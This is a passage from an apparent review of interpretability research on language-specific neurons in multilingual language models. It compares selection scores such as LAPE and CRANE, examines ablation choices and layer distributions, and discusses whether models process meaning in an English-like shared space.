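where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It normalizes the results within each layer and looks for neurons with a high value in the target language and low values in the others.

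Kurtosis is an odd choice for this purpose, because it is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 1 in one text out of 100 and zero in the others has a kurtosis of 98. If its relevance is instead 0.9 in half of the texts and 1.1 in the other half, the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value, although the neuron matters in every text. A signal for the language itself should matter in nearly every text, so CRANE may miss it and select neurons for particular words or topics instead. Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidates, which they then test by masking, but masking can't recover neurons that the ranking missed.

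They masked the candidates in LLaMA-2 7B by setting their outputs to zero, and did the same with LAPE neurons and random neurons in equal numbers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on a multiple-choice test in each language (MMLU, C-Eval and Belebele). A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
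| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.47 |
| Random, for English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Random, for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

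LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of two ratios,

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \max_{\ell' \neq \ell} \Delta_{\ell'}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the loss in the target language and $S_\ell$ the original score. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, $P$ is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and $R$ is 14.9/37.2, or 0.40, which gives 0.47.

Le and Li conclude that each set of neurons matters most for one language but also takes part in processing others. The Vietnamese results support this, but the Chinese results don't, because masking the Chinese neurons hurt both other languages more than Chinese and hurt Chinese less than masking random neurons did. The English result depends on how the loss in performance is measured. All three tests offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. As a share of the model's margin over guessing, masking the English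 neurons hurt English least, removing 53% of the margin in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese.

LAPE's near-zero scores don't show that its neurons are useless either. A multiple-choice test requires the model to understand a question and pick an option, so a neuron that helps it write Vietnamese words could be inactive. Written answers test such neurons better, but LAPE did poorly on those too. In the chat version of the model, masking LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers only from 6.8 to 6.7 out of 10, while masking CRANE's lowered it to 6.2. Tang and colleagues had found much larger effects in a model ten times the size. Le and Li also selected their neurons in the base model and used them in the chat version, which may have weakened the effects of both methods.

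### Activation-based selection with large effects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, reach nearly the opposite result with a score based only on activations. They average the absolute value of what each neuron passes to the output matrix, which in a gated block is the product of its two factors. If $M_{d,n}$ is this average for neuron $n$ on text of type $d$, the neuron's share for that type is

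$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

The experiment used four types of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and program code) and set the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each type to zero. The 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity were excluded before this selection, because removing them harms the model on every type of text.

Masking a type's own neurons raised its mean negative log-probability per token by an average of 1.8 in a Qwen2.5 model, 2.2 in a Llama 3.2 model and 3.4 in a Mistral model, after subtracting the effect of masking random neurons. The average effect on the other types was close to zero. Masking Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the mean negative log-probability by 8.6 for Chinese, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, and by 0.013 for English.

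Neurons that respond selectively to a language can therefore be necessary for predicting text in it. The study differs from CRANE in its score, models and measure, and the measure probably matters a great deal, because predicting each word of a Chinese text requires the model to favour Chinese tokens, whereas choosing an answer hardly does. Chinese was also the only language tested in a non-Latin script, so the result doesn't show whether the neurons are specific to Chinese or to Chinese characters.

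Armstrong and colleagues ran the same procedure on school and university subjects for comparison. A simple classifier identified the subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy, yet no neuron had a share above 60% for any subject, and masking the top neurons had little selective effect. So a model can represent a distinction clearly without depending on separate neurons for it. They suggest that models develop separate neurons for languages because different languages share very few tokens, while texts on biology and physics share most of theirs. This explanation is consistent with the token-statistics view, but they did not test it by varying the training data.

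### Random neurons and damage elsewhere

In their main random controls, Zhao's and Armstrong's groups matched only the number of neurons removed. If a method tends to select highly active neurons, removing them will disturb the model more than removing average neurons, whatever their function. A fairer control uses neurons from the same layers with similar activity.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* comes closest to matching the size of the intervention. It moved random neurons by the same number of standard deviations as the selected ones and matched the number of neurons in each layer. Moving the selected neurons raised the negative log-probability by 1.198 in the target language and 0.006 in the others, while moving the random neurons raised it by 0.013 in both. This is strong evidence for selectivity, although a standard deviation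 can be a larger change in one neuron than in another, and neurons write vectors of different lengths.

A random set of neurons may include an important one, so a control needs several random sets. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five. Removing selected units of the residual stream lowered accuracy, but removing random ones lowered it almost as much. Without the control, the drop would have looked like evidence that the selected units mattered more than others.

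The measured damage to other languages also depends on the test. CRANE uses a different exam for each language, which makes losses hard to compare. Perplexity can miss damage that other tests detect. In the Llama 3.2 model that Armstrong and colleagues used, masking the Chinese neurons reduced accuracy on English mathematics problems to 10 percentage points below the level with random neurons masked, even though masking had hardly any average effect on perplexity outside the target type. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 150 problems, so the gap is about 15 problems and could partly be chance.

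### When zero is an unusual value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a gated neuron has a gate value of 1.5 on Hindi and 0.5 on every other language, and a second factor of 2 on all text. It writes its vector with a weight $w$ of 3 on Hindi and 1 on other languages. A later neuron computes $\max(0,\ 0.5 - w)$, so it outputs 0 on all normal text.

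| Text | Gate value | Weight $w$ | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, unchanged | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Other languages, unchanged | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Any language, gate fixed at zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any language, gate fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Fixing the gate at zero activates the later neuron in every language, including English, where the first neuron carried no special signal. The model then does worse on English text, which makes the first neuron look less specific to Hindi than it is. On Hindi text, the damage comes from both losing the Hindi signal (the drop from 3 to 1) and adding a new disturbance (the drop from 1 to 0). Fixing the gate at 1, its usual value in other languages, removes only the Hindi signal. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) describes the same danger for connections inside a model, where a zero can itself act as a strong signal if the value is rarely zero.

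Whether it is reasonable to set a neuron to zero depends on the neuron. The DLN researchers describe four patterns among the neurons they select. Some neurons are positive only in their own language, and some are negative only there. Others are positive in all languages, or negative in all of them, but have a distinct range in one. LAPE is suited to the first pattern, for which zero is close to the usual value in other languages. Zero should also be fairly safe for Armstrong and colleagues' neurons, which are relatively quiet outside their own type of text. Zero is a poor choice for the neuron in the table and for DLN's English neurons with negative means, which look unnecessary when set to zero.

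Using an average requires choosing which texts to average over. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), replacing an activation with an average, or with its value on another input, deletes only the information that varies across the reference texts. If the average for the neuron in the table covered Hindi and three other languages equally, the weight would be 1.5, and a quarter of the difference between Hindi and the rest would remain. Averaging over only the other languages avoids this.

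The average activation may still be a value the neuron rarely takes. For example, if the activation is 0 on half of the tokens and 2 on the rest, the average is 1, a value the neuron never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value as the replacement instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling, which copies the activation from a different input, because every replacement is a value that occurs in practice. For language neurons, a translation of the same sentence would be a good source, since an unrelated sentence would change the topic as well as the language.

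In gated blocks, the result also depends on which number the researchers fix. If the second factor of the neuron in the table were −2 on Hindi, fixing the gate value at 0.5 would give a weight of −1, which occurs in no language. Fixing the product of the two factors avoids this problem. When the DLN researchers selected neurons by the product and then fixed it, damage in the target language was 97 times the damage elsewhere, compared with 194 times when they fixed the gate value. They attribute the weaker result to the product's averages differing less between languages.

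Other studies disagree on which replacement does the most damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing with zero did less damage than replacing with the average in image networks, while *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive in a language model. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the choice of replacement changed the result by at most seven points when the researchers removed the important components. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros and 3% with resampling. Tests that remove a small set of neurons may therefore be less sensitive to the choice of replacement, but the English neurons show that they can still go wrong.

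One could also search for the constant that harms the model least, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), so that a badly chosen constant can't explain the remaining damage. The search would have to cover several languages, because on Hindi text alone it could settle near the neuron's usual Hindi value and leave the signal in place.

### Neurons active in every language

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, studied the neurons that other work leaves out. They gave BLOOMZ-7B the same example in ten languages and grouped its neurons by whether their activation on the last token was above zero in all ten languages, several, one or none. They then set the activations of each group to zero. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

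| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| Active in all languages | 9.85% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Active in several | 10.30% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Active in one | 3.12% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Active in none | 76.73% | 36.6 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |

The neurons active in all ten languages matter far more than the others, even though there were slightly fewer of them. They also contribute most to the output of their blocks. Wang and colleagues measure this contribution as activation size times vector length, which is nearly the score Zhao and colleagues use for feed-forward neurons. A high score on that measure is therefore at least as much a sign of general importance as of a link to a particular language.

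The result doesn't show that LAPE's neurons are unnecessary, because "active in one language" means something different here. The label describes a neuron's state on a single token, and almost no neuron kept the same label across all examples. Suppose a neuron fires on 80% of Hindi tokens and 5% of tokens in each of nine other languages. If these events are independent, it will be active in Hindi alone on $0.8 \times 0.95^9$ of the examples, or about half. LAPE would classify this neuron as highly specific, but under this method its label would keep changing between examples.

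XNLI also has only three possible answers, so 3.5% is far below the 33% expected from guessing. The model must often have stopped giving valid answers. That failure is weak evidence about what the neurons did for German in particular.

Inactive neurons are sometimes needed, as the fifth row shows. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in that group stayed inactive on every token of an input, so many in the group may have been active earlier in the text.

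In a second task, the model had to answer questions in various languages using new information given in English. Removing 5% of neurons at random cut accuracy in Russian from 30.6 to 0.8, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect of random removal as minimal. Removing the neurons active in one language left accuracy at 30.4. Removing 25% at random gave 1.1, so the damage didn't grow with the number of neurons removed. Something other than the loss of individual neurons may have caused the drop, and the comparison between groups of neurons is unreliable on this task.

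### Programming languages

Setting the neurons that LAPE selects for a language to zero sometimes harms that language no more than others. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to English and eleven programming languages. They selected the same number of neurons for each language, set increasing numbers of them to zero, and considered a set effective if this raised perplexity more in its own language than in the others.

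In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for most of the languages, but the difference was small for C# and Java. Among the seven programming languages with parallel programs, C# had the internal representations that best matched the others overall. In CodeLlama 7B, which was trained further on code, LAPE found effective neurons only for English. Deactivating more than 12,500 neurons for a programming language sometimes hurt other languages more than the intended one.

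Kargaran and colleagues conclude that closely related programming languages share their neurons. Java and C# share much of their syntax and many keywords, so either tokens or more abstract structure could explain the shared neurons. The English result is the opposite of the result among natural languages, where LAPE finds few effective neurons for English. English looks much more distinct next to Java than next to French, which suggests that whether a neuron is necessary for a language, like whether it is selective for it, partly depends on which languages are compared.

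### Neurons for culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked whether some neurons are specific to a culture rather than its language. They computed LAPE on Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and the same entropy score on proverbs, survey statements, social norms and other cultural texts. They then excluded the associated language's neurons from each culture's set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

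Setting these remaining neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B affected perplexity on the cultural texts about 76% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. The damage was mostly limited to the targeted culture, and zeroing random sets of similar size had a negligible effect. Namazifard and Galke infer that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language.

The subtraction can't establish that the remaining neurons are purely cultural, because it removes only the language neurons that met LAPE's 1% cutoff. A German neuron that narrowly missed the cutoff on Wikipedia could meet it on the cultural texts and be counted as purely cultural. Selections of this kind can also easily differ, as LAPE's and DLN's did.

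The remaining neurons may be used for German as it appears in proverbs and conversation, which are rare in Wikipedia. If so, the experiment would show that LAPE's usual selection misses neurons needed for a language in other kinds of text. Texts about German customs written in Persian, and texts about Persian customs written in German, would help distinguish the two explanations.

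## Why these neurons are reported in the first and last layers

Tang and colleagues counted the neurons that LAPE selects in each of the 80 layers of LLaMA-2 70B. Layer 2 has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues found a similar pattern in XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2 models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. They ranked neurons for each language, and the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 are mostly in the first and last few layers. The middle 1,000, whose output is only weakly related to the language, are mostly in the middle layers.

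"The first and last layers" is only a rough description. The table adds up the layer counts that Tang and colleagues list for each language, so a neuron specific to two languages is counted twice.

| Model | First two layers | Rest of the first half | Second half, up to the last four | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 26% | 9% | 47% | 18% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 22% | 11% | 47% | 19% |
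| BLOOM 7.1B | 0% | under 1% | 16% | 83% |

In LLaMA-2, the early peak is only a layer or two wide, and almost half of the neurons are in the second half of the model, before the last four layers. BLOOM 7.1B has no early peak.

### From tokens to meaning and back

The usual explanation is that the model processes text in three stages, an account that *When Meanings Meet* (2026) traces to five earlier studies. Suppose the input is किताब बहुत अच्छी है ("the book is very good"). The first layers combine the pieces of किताब into a word and build a vector close to the one for the English *book*, which takes neurons that respond to Hindi tokens. The middle layers determine the sentence's meaning and what should come next, using neurons that can do this for any language. The last layers turn the result into scores for particular Hindi tokens, which again takes neurons tied to Hindi. An encoder can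 stop before this last step because it doesn't generate text, so Kojima and colleagues expect language-specific processing to matter more in decoders.

Tang and colleagues support this account with questions translated into several languages. At each layer of LLaMA-2 70B, they measured how similar the vectors for the translations were. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then gradually falls, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. This is weak evidence on its own, since both the similarity and the neuron counts could change in the first and last layers just because those layers are close to the tokens.

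Zhao and colleagues obtained more direct results in Vicuna. Deactivating their selected neurons in the first layers lowered reading scores in other languages but hardly in English, as expected if those layers convert other languages into a form that English text already has. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, also describe a practical use of the idea. Bandarkar and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a language and another on reasoning, then combined the outer layers of the first with the middle layers of the second. The combined model reasoned better in several languages.

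### Reading the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for the middle stage itself. They gave Llama-2 models non-English prompts with only one correct next token and applied the logit lens at each layer. For each candidate language $\ell$, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer $w_\ell$ in that language:

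$$s(\ell) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. *Do Llamas Work in English?* reports three phases. In the early layers, the lens finds no clear answer. Then it often finds the English word for the answer, and only in the last layers does the word in the right language overtake it.

The logit lens shows what the model could write at a given layer, but not whether later layers use it. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (2024), Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal vectors, much as Saji and colleagues later did with the Hindi word for "elephant". Dumas and colleagues concluded that the model has language-independent representations of concepts.

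Martins and Dunn, in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) for language-specific features in the first and last layers, shared features in between, and some reasoning in English. Like the other two studies, the Anthropic paper supports the stages but doesn't show that the neurons found with LAPE do the converting.

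### Neurons that move text between languages

Tezuka and Inoue tried to find neurons that move a sentence's vector between the region of its own language and a region shared across languages. They call these transfer neurons and propose two types: Type-1 neurons, which move the vector towards the shared region, and Type-2 neurons, which move it back. They tested this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian alongside English.

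One check for a shared region compared the nearest neighbours of sentences and their translations. For an English sentence and its Japanese translation, these are the five other English sentences and the five other Japanese sentences with the closest vectors. If two of the five English neighbours have translations among the five Japanese neighbours, the overlap is 0.4. Average overlap peaked in the middle layers for all four languages. A plot of the vectors' two main directions of variation also showed the languages starting apart, coming together in the middle layers, and separating again. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

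They then scored each neuron by how far it moves a vector towards a target. If $h$ is the vector just before the feed-forward block adds its output, $a_i v_i$ is what neuron $i$ writes, and $C$ is the centre of the target region at that layer, the score is the average over sentences of

$$\cos(h + a_i v_i,\ C) - \cos(h,\ C)$$

For Type-1 neurons, $C$ is the average over English sentences and their translations, and for Type-2 neurons it is the average for the language itself. Tezuka and Inoue searched for Type-1 neurons only in layers 1 to 20 and for Type-2 neurons only in layers 21 to 32, so they assumed, and did not test, that Type-1 neurons come before Type-2 neurons. Within those ranges, Type-1 neurons were common in the first and middle layers, and Type-2 neurons were mostly in the final layer.

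Setting the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons (about 0.2% of the model's neurons) to zero removed much of the difference in similarity between true translations and unrelated sentence pairs. Setting 1,000 random neurons from the same layers to zero had almost no effect. Setting the Type-2 neurons to zero delayed the vectors' return to their own language's region.

The table shows two more results for Llama 3 8B. The correlation ratio is the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that depends on whether the text is in the given language, averaged over the top 1,000 neurons. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 1, on questions the model had already answered fairly well.

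| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ratio, Type-1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Correlation ratio, Type-2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| F1, no change | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change in F1, Type-1 neurons off | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change in F1, random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Type-1 neurons are hardly language-specific, except in Japanese. Tezuka and Inoue explain that all Type-1 neurons move vectors towards the same region, so languages can share them (the Dutch and Italian sets have a Jaccard similarity of 0.75), while Type-2 neurons move vectors to different regions. This explains a late peak in language-specific neurons well, but it explains an early peak only for languages that start far from English.

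They also conclude that Type-1 neurons are essential for reasoning because they bring the question into the shared region. But turning these neurons off did the most damage in Dutch and Italian and the least in Korean. Dutch and Italian start closest to English, so they should need the least help reaching the shared region. The neurons may instead do general work that all the languages depend on. Testing English questions with the same neurons turned off would help settle this.

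### Is the shared space English?

Researchers who accept a shared middle stage disagree about what it consists of. Martins and Dunn describe two positions. One, associated with Zhao and colleagues and with Schut and colleagues, is that the model works in English and then translates. The other, which Wendler and colleagues favour, is that the model works with abstract concepts, which lie nearer to English because English dominated the training data.

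Tang and colleagues tested for such a dominant language by removing each language's average vector and replacing it with another's. For a sentence vector $h_k$ in language $k$, they computed

$$\hat{h}_k = h_k - v_k + v_c$$

where $v_k$ and $v_c$ are the averages for language $k$ and a candidate language $c$, and measured how similar the result was to the same sentence in $c$. In LLaMA-2 70B, English was clearly the best candidate. In the largest BLOOM model, whose training data were more balanced, several languages did well, including English and Chinese. According to Martins and Dunn, Zhao and colleagues similarly found that a Chinese version of Llama reasons mainly in Chinese. The special role of English therefore seems to come from the training data.

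Even in one model, the answer depends on the method used. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before reading the vector. The third did not use the vocabulary. It modelled each language's vectors at a layer as a cloud of points and calculated which cloud a new vector most probably belonged to.

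On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two instruments did. The gap was especially clear between half and three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still pointed strongly to English but the clouds already pointed to the language of the question. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, all three instruments gave English little weight.

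These readings can all be correct. A vector may have one component that marks the text as Turkish but barely affects any token's score, and another for "book" that is closest to the output vector of the English word. The vector would then lie in the Turkish cloud but decode as *book*. However, the tuned lens may show the output language too early because it is trained to predict the final layer. The clouds may also reflect script or tokenization. Bayazit and colleagues found consistent results across subjects such as science and the humanities, but this does not rule out an influence of script.

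Gurgurov and colleagues applied the logit lens and an automatic language classifier to Aya Expanse and found English tokens in nearly every layer, even though the model supports 23 languages. This could reflect which words are easiest to decode rather than the language in which the model works.

*Double Trouble* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that the shared space is simply English. It compares models trained on matched English text plus one of eight other languages. The added language changed where English concepts lie inside the model, and on average the change was largest in the middle layers. If those layers were an English space that other languages only use, we would expect them to change least.

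### Newer models and other scores

Gurgurov and colleagues ran LAPE on 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse, and found the neurons mostly in the later layers. In Llama 3.1, they are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32 (counting from zero) and peak at layers 27 and 28. The first half of the model has only small increases around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that newer models differ in architecture or training data, and point out that studies of sparse features also find language features in the middle to late layers.

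Studies disagree partly because they score neurons differently. In Aya Expanse 8B, LAPE finds a peak in the late layers, but Tezuka and Inoue found language-specific neurons at both ends when they ranked neurons by correlation ratio. In BLOOM, LAPE finds no early peak, while Kojima and colleagues' ranking finds a peak at each end, though the BLOOM models differed in size. LAPE misses neurons that signal a language with negative activations, which the other two scores include. LAPE also sets one activation threshold for the whole model, so a layer where few neurons fire on many tokens contributes few or none, however selective its neurons are.

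The models must differ too, because LAPE finds an early peak in LLaMA-2. The tokenizer may be the reason, since BLOOM and the newer models have much larger vocabularies than LLaMA-2. With a small vocabulary, the tokenizer splits non-English words into short pieces that recur constantly, so an early neuron that responds to a few of these pieces could fire often enough for LAPE to select it. A larger vocabulary divides the same text among many more distinct tokens, so each one is rarer.

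The counts in layer 2 of LLaMA-2 70B partly fit this explanation. Vietnamese, with its many accented letters, has the most neurons there (1,589), and English has the fewest (117). But Spanish has more (1,155) than Chinese (886), which doesn't obviously follow from the explanation. LLaMA-2 and BLOOM also differ in many ways besides their tokenizers, so a proper test would require training two models that differ only in vocabulary size.

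### Language identity in every layer

Martins and Dunn question whether the middle layers are language-neutral. They took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B. At each of the model's 16 layers, they averaged the token vectors in each sentence, then averaged these sentence vectors by language to find each language's centre. They then checked which centre was nearest to each sentence.

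The languages were hardest to separate near the start of the model, not in the middle. In layer 8, in the middle, 99.7% of Portuguese, 98.4% of Spanish and 99.1% of French sentences were nearest to their own language's centre. The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. In transcripts of TED talks, the lowest was 92.1%, for French in layer 3.

They also trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognize about 200 languages, using 5,000 sentences per language. Its average F1 was 0.91 in the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.90 in every other layer. Guessing would give less than 0.01. The classifier recognized Thai almost perfectly, and Thai is the only language in the collection that uses the Thai script. Its F1 for Hindi was only 0.74 to 0.77, because it confused Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari.

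Martins and Dunn conclude that layers differ only in how strongly they express the language, and that language organizes the vectors more than content does. Their results support the first claim, but only for the one small model they tested. The nearest-centre test can't support the second claim, because each centre averages over thousands of sentences and so contains no particular content to compare with language.

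### Few selective neurons and plenty of language information

A hypothetical example shows how little language information the nearest-centre test requires. Suppose each sentence vector is the sum of a meaning part and a language part. The meaning part lies 10 units from its average, in a random direction in 2,048-dimensional space, and the language parts of Spanish and Portuguese are 1 unit apart. A Spanish sentence and its Portuguese translation are then nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity of about 0.995 when measured from the overall average.

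A sentence is nearer to the wrong centre only if its meaning shifts it by more than 0.5 towards that centre, along the line between the two. The typical shift along any one line is $10/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.22, so about 99% of the sentences will be nearest to the right centre, even though the vectors consist almost entirely of shared meaning. The merging that Tezuka and Inoue saw in their plots is compatible with this, because a plot of two directions can't show a separation along a third.

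The middle layers can preserve this information without many language-specific neurons, because the residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers have written unless a later layer cancels it. If layer 2 adds a vector that marks the text as Spanish, the vector can still be present in layer 8 even if no neuron in between has responded to Spanish. LAPE measures neuron activity within each layer, while the classifier reads the sum of everything written up to that point.

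Neurons can also carry information about language jointly without being individually selective. For example, if 1,000 independent neurons each fire on 52% of Spanish tokens and 48% of Portuguese ones, counting how many fire identifies the language of a single token about 90% of the time. But each neuron's entropy is almost at its maximum, so LAPE would select none of them.

The results also depend on which tokens' vectors the researchers use. Martins and Dunn average the vectors over all tokens, so each token's identity contributes to the result. Tezuka and Inoue use only the last token's vector, and that token can be a punctuation mark that many languages share.

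### Differences between tokens

A simpler explanation for the peaks in the first and last layers is that these layers are closest to the tokens, which differ between languages. The first layers receive vectors that are still nearly embeddings, and the last layers raise the scores of particular tokens. Neurons in both places would then activate differently across languages even if the model did not convert text into a shared meaning.

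The distribution in LLaMA-2 70B fits this explanation for the outermost layers. Chinese and Japanese, whose characters the other languages don't use, have 29% and 24% of their neurons in the last four layers, compared with 14 to 16% for the four Latin-script languages other than English. French, Spanish and Indonesian have about a quarter of their neurons in layers 54 to 63, where Chinese and Japanese have about a tenth. Neurons that distinguish languages with a common alphabet thus tend to be in earlier layers, which closeness to the output doesn't explain well.

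To keep the tokens constant, Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They put a sentence in one language, such as Portuguese or French, before each and averaged only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence. In layer 5, 77% of the ambiguous sentences were nearest to the Spanish centre when they stood alone. After a Portuguese sentence, all of them were nearest to the Portuguese centre, and after a French one, all were nearest to the French centre. Identical tokens therefore produce different vectors depending on the language of the preceding sentence.

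The preceding sentence had much less effect in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. Martins and Dunn take this as a sign that the outer layers contain more language-specific information. The token explanation also predicts this result, because a sentence's own tokens would largely determine its position in those layers, whatever sentence came before it.

The experiment has two weaknesses. In the paper's printed examples, the preceding sentence is always the same for each language, so attention may have carried over something about that sentence rather than its language. The centres also come from parliamentary speech and fit these short sentences poorly in some late layers. In layer 15, every short sentence was nearest to the French centre, even after Portuguese or Spanish context. This poor fit also weakens the paper's conclusion that the model tends to treat ambiguous sentences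 as Spanish.

The three-stage account and the token explanation are compatible, since converting tokens into meaning requires neurons that respond to tokens. They differ on whether the early language-specific neurons do the converting or only respond to the text. Tezuka and Inoue's experiment doesn't resolve this, because most of the neurons that mattered for the conversion weren't language-specific. The two explanations are even harder to tell apart in the last layers, because moving a vector into the Japanese region of the final layer may do little more than raise the scores of Japanese tokens.

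Recording individual neurons on the ambiguous sentences could help show whether early neurons respond only to tokens. A neuron that does should behave the same whether the sentence follows Portuguese or Spanish text, at least in the first block's response to the current token. If it behaves differently, it must be using context.

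## How these neurons form and change in training

A model could develop language-specific neurons in two ways. It could start with separate neurons for each language and later merge most of them, leaving the unmerged ones language-specific. Or it could build shared processing first and then add neurons that direct the output into a particular language. In both cases, once the neurons for meaning no longer indicate the language, another part of the model must do so. The German neuron in Pythia doesn't show which explanation is right, because it formed early but the model came to depend on it only later.

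### Language identity early and late in pretraining

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed three models through pretraining. Two are BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, whose developers released a few checkpoints. The third is their own 257-million-parameter model, trained on equal amounts of text in 16 languages, twelve written in Latin script and four in Cyrillic. Riemenschneider and Frank saved checkpoints of this model at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and also every 5,000 steps.

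They first tested how easily a linear classifier could recognize the language from a single token's vector. For each language, they picked one random token from each of 100 sentences and trained the classifier on 80 of the vectors, separately at each layer. In BLOOM-560M, the classifier was accurate in every layer at step 1,000. At step 400,000, its accuracy in the first layer was only 57%. Accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered, matching the accuracy at step 1,000 in the last layers. It was still high in every layer at step 10,000, so the change happened after that step.

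Riemenschneider and Frank see this as an early sign of compression. They hypothesize that a model lacks the capacity to store everything separately for each language, so it gradually replaces separate representations with shared ones.

The drop in the first layer may have a simpler cause. An untrained attention head attends almost evenly to the preceding tokens, so its output is roughly an average of the text so far, which identifies the language well. As the heads learn to focus on particular tokens, the first layer loses this average even if no representations merge.

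The 57% is also far above chance, since BLOOM covers dozens of languages. Martins and Dunn's classifier recognized about 200 languages in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but it had an easier task because it received the average over a whole sentence. In layers near the input, a single comma or digit gives little indication of the language, so the two results don't conflict.

According to *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025), Blevins and colleagues found in 2022 that different kinds of linguistic knowledge emerge at different stages of training and in different layers of the encoder XLM-R, and that the best checkpoint depends on the language and the task.

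### Concepts that merge across languages

To look for merging directly, Riemenschneider and Frank traced neurons for 200 word senses, such as *earthquake* and *joy*. For each sense, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, then machine-translated them into the other languages. They scored every feed-forward neuron by average precision, as Kojima and colleagues did for languages. A neuron scores high if its activation is generally higher for sentences with the sense than for the others in the same language. They used the neuron's maximum activation over the sentence rather than its average, which makes sense because a single word can express a concept.

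This gives one score per neuron for each sense in each language. If the same neurons detect earthquakes in Spanish and in Hindi, the two lists of scores correlate. In BLOOM-560M, these correlations were weak at step 1,000, much stronger by step 100,000 and almost unchanged after that. By the end of training, two languages shared on average about 83 of their top 500 neurons for a sense, whereas two random selections of 500 from the roughly 100,000 neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks would share two or three.

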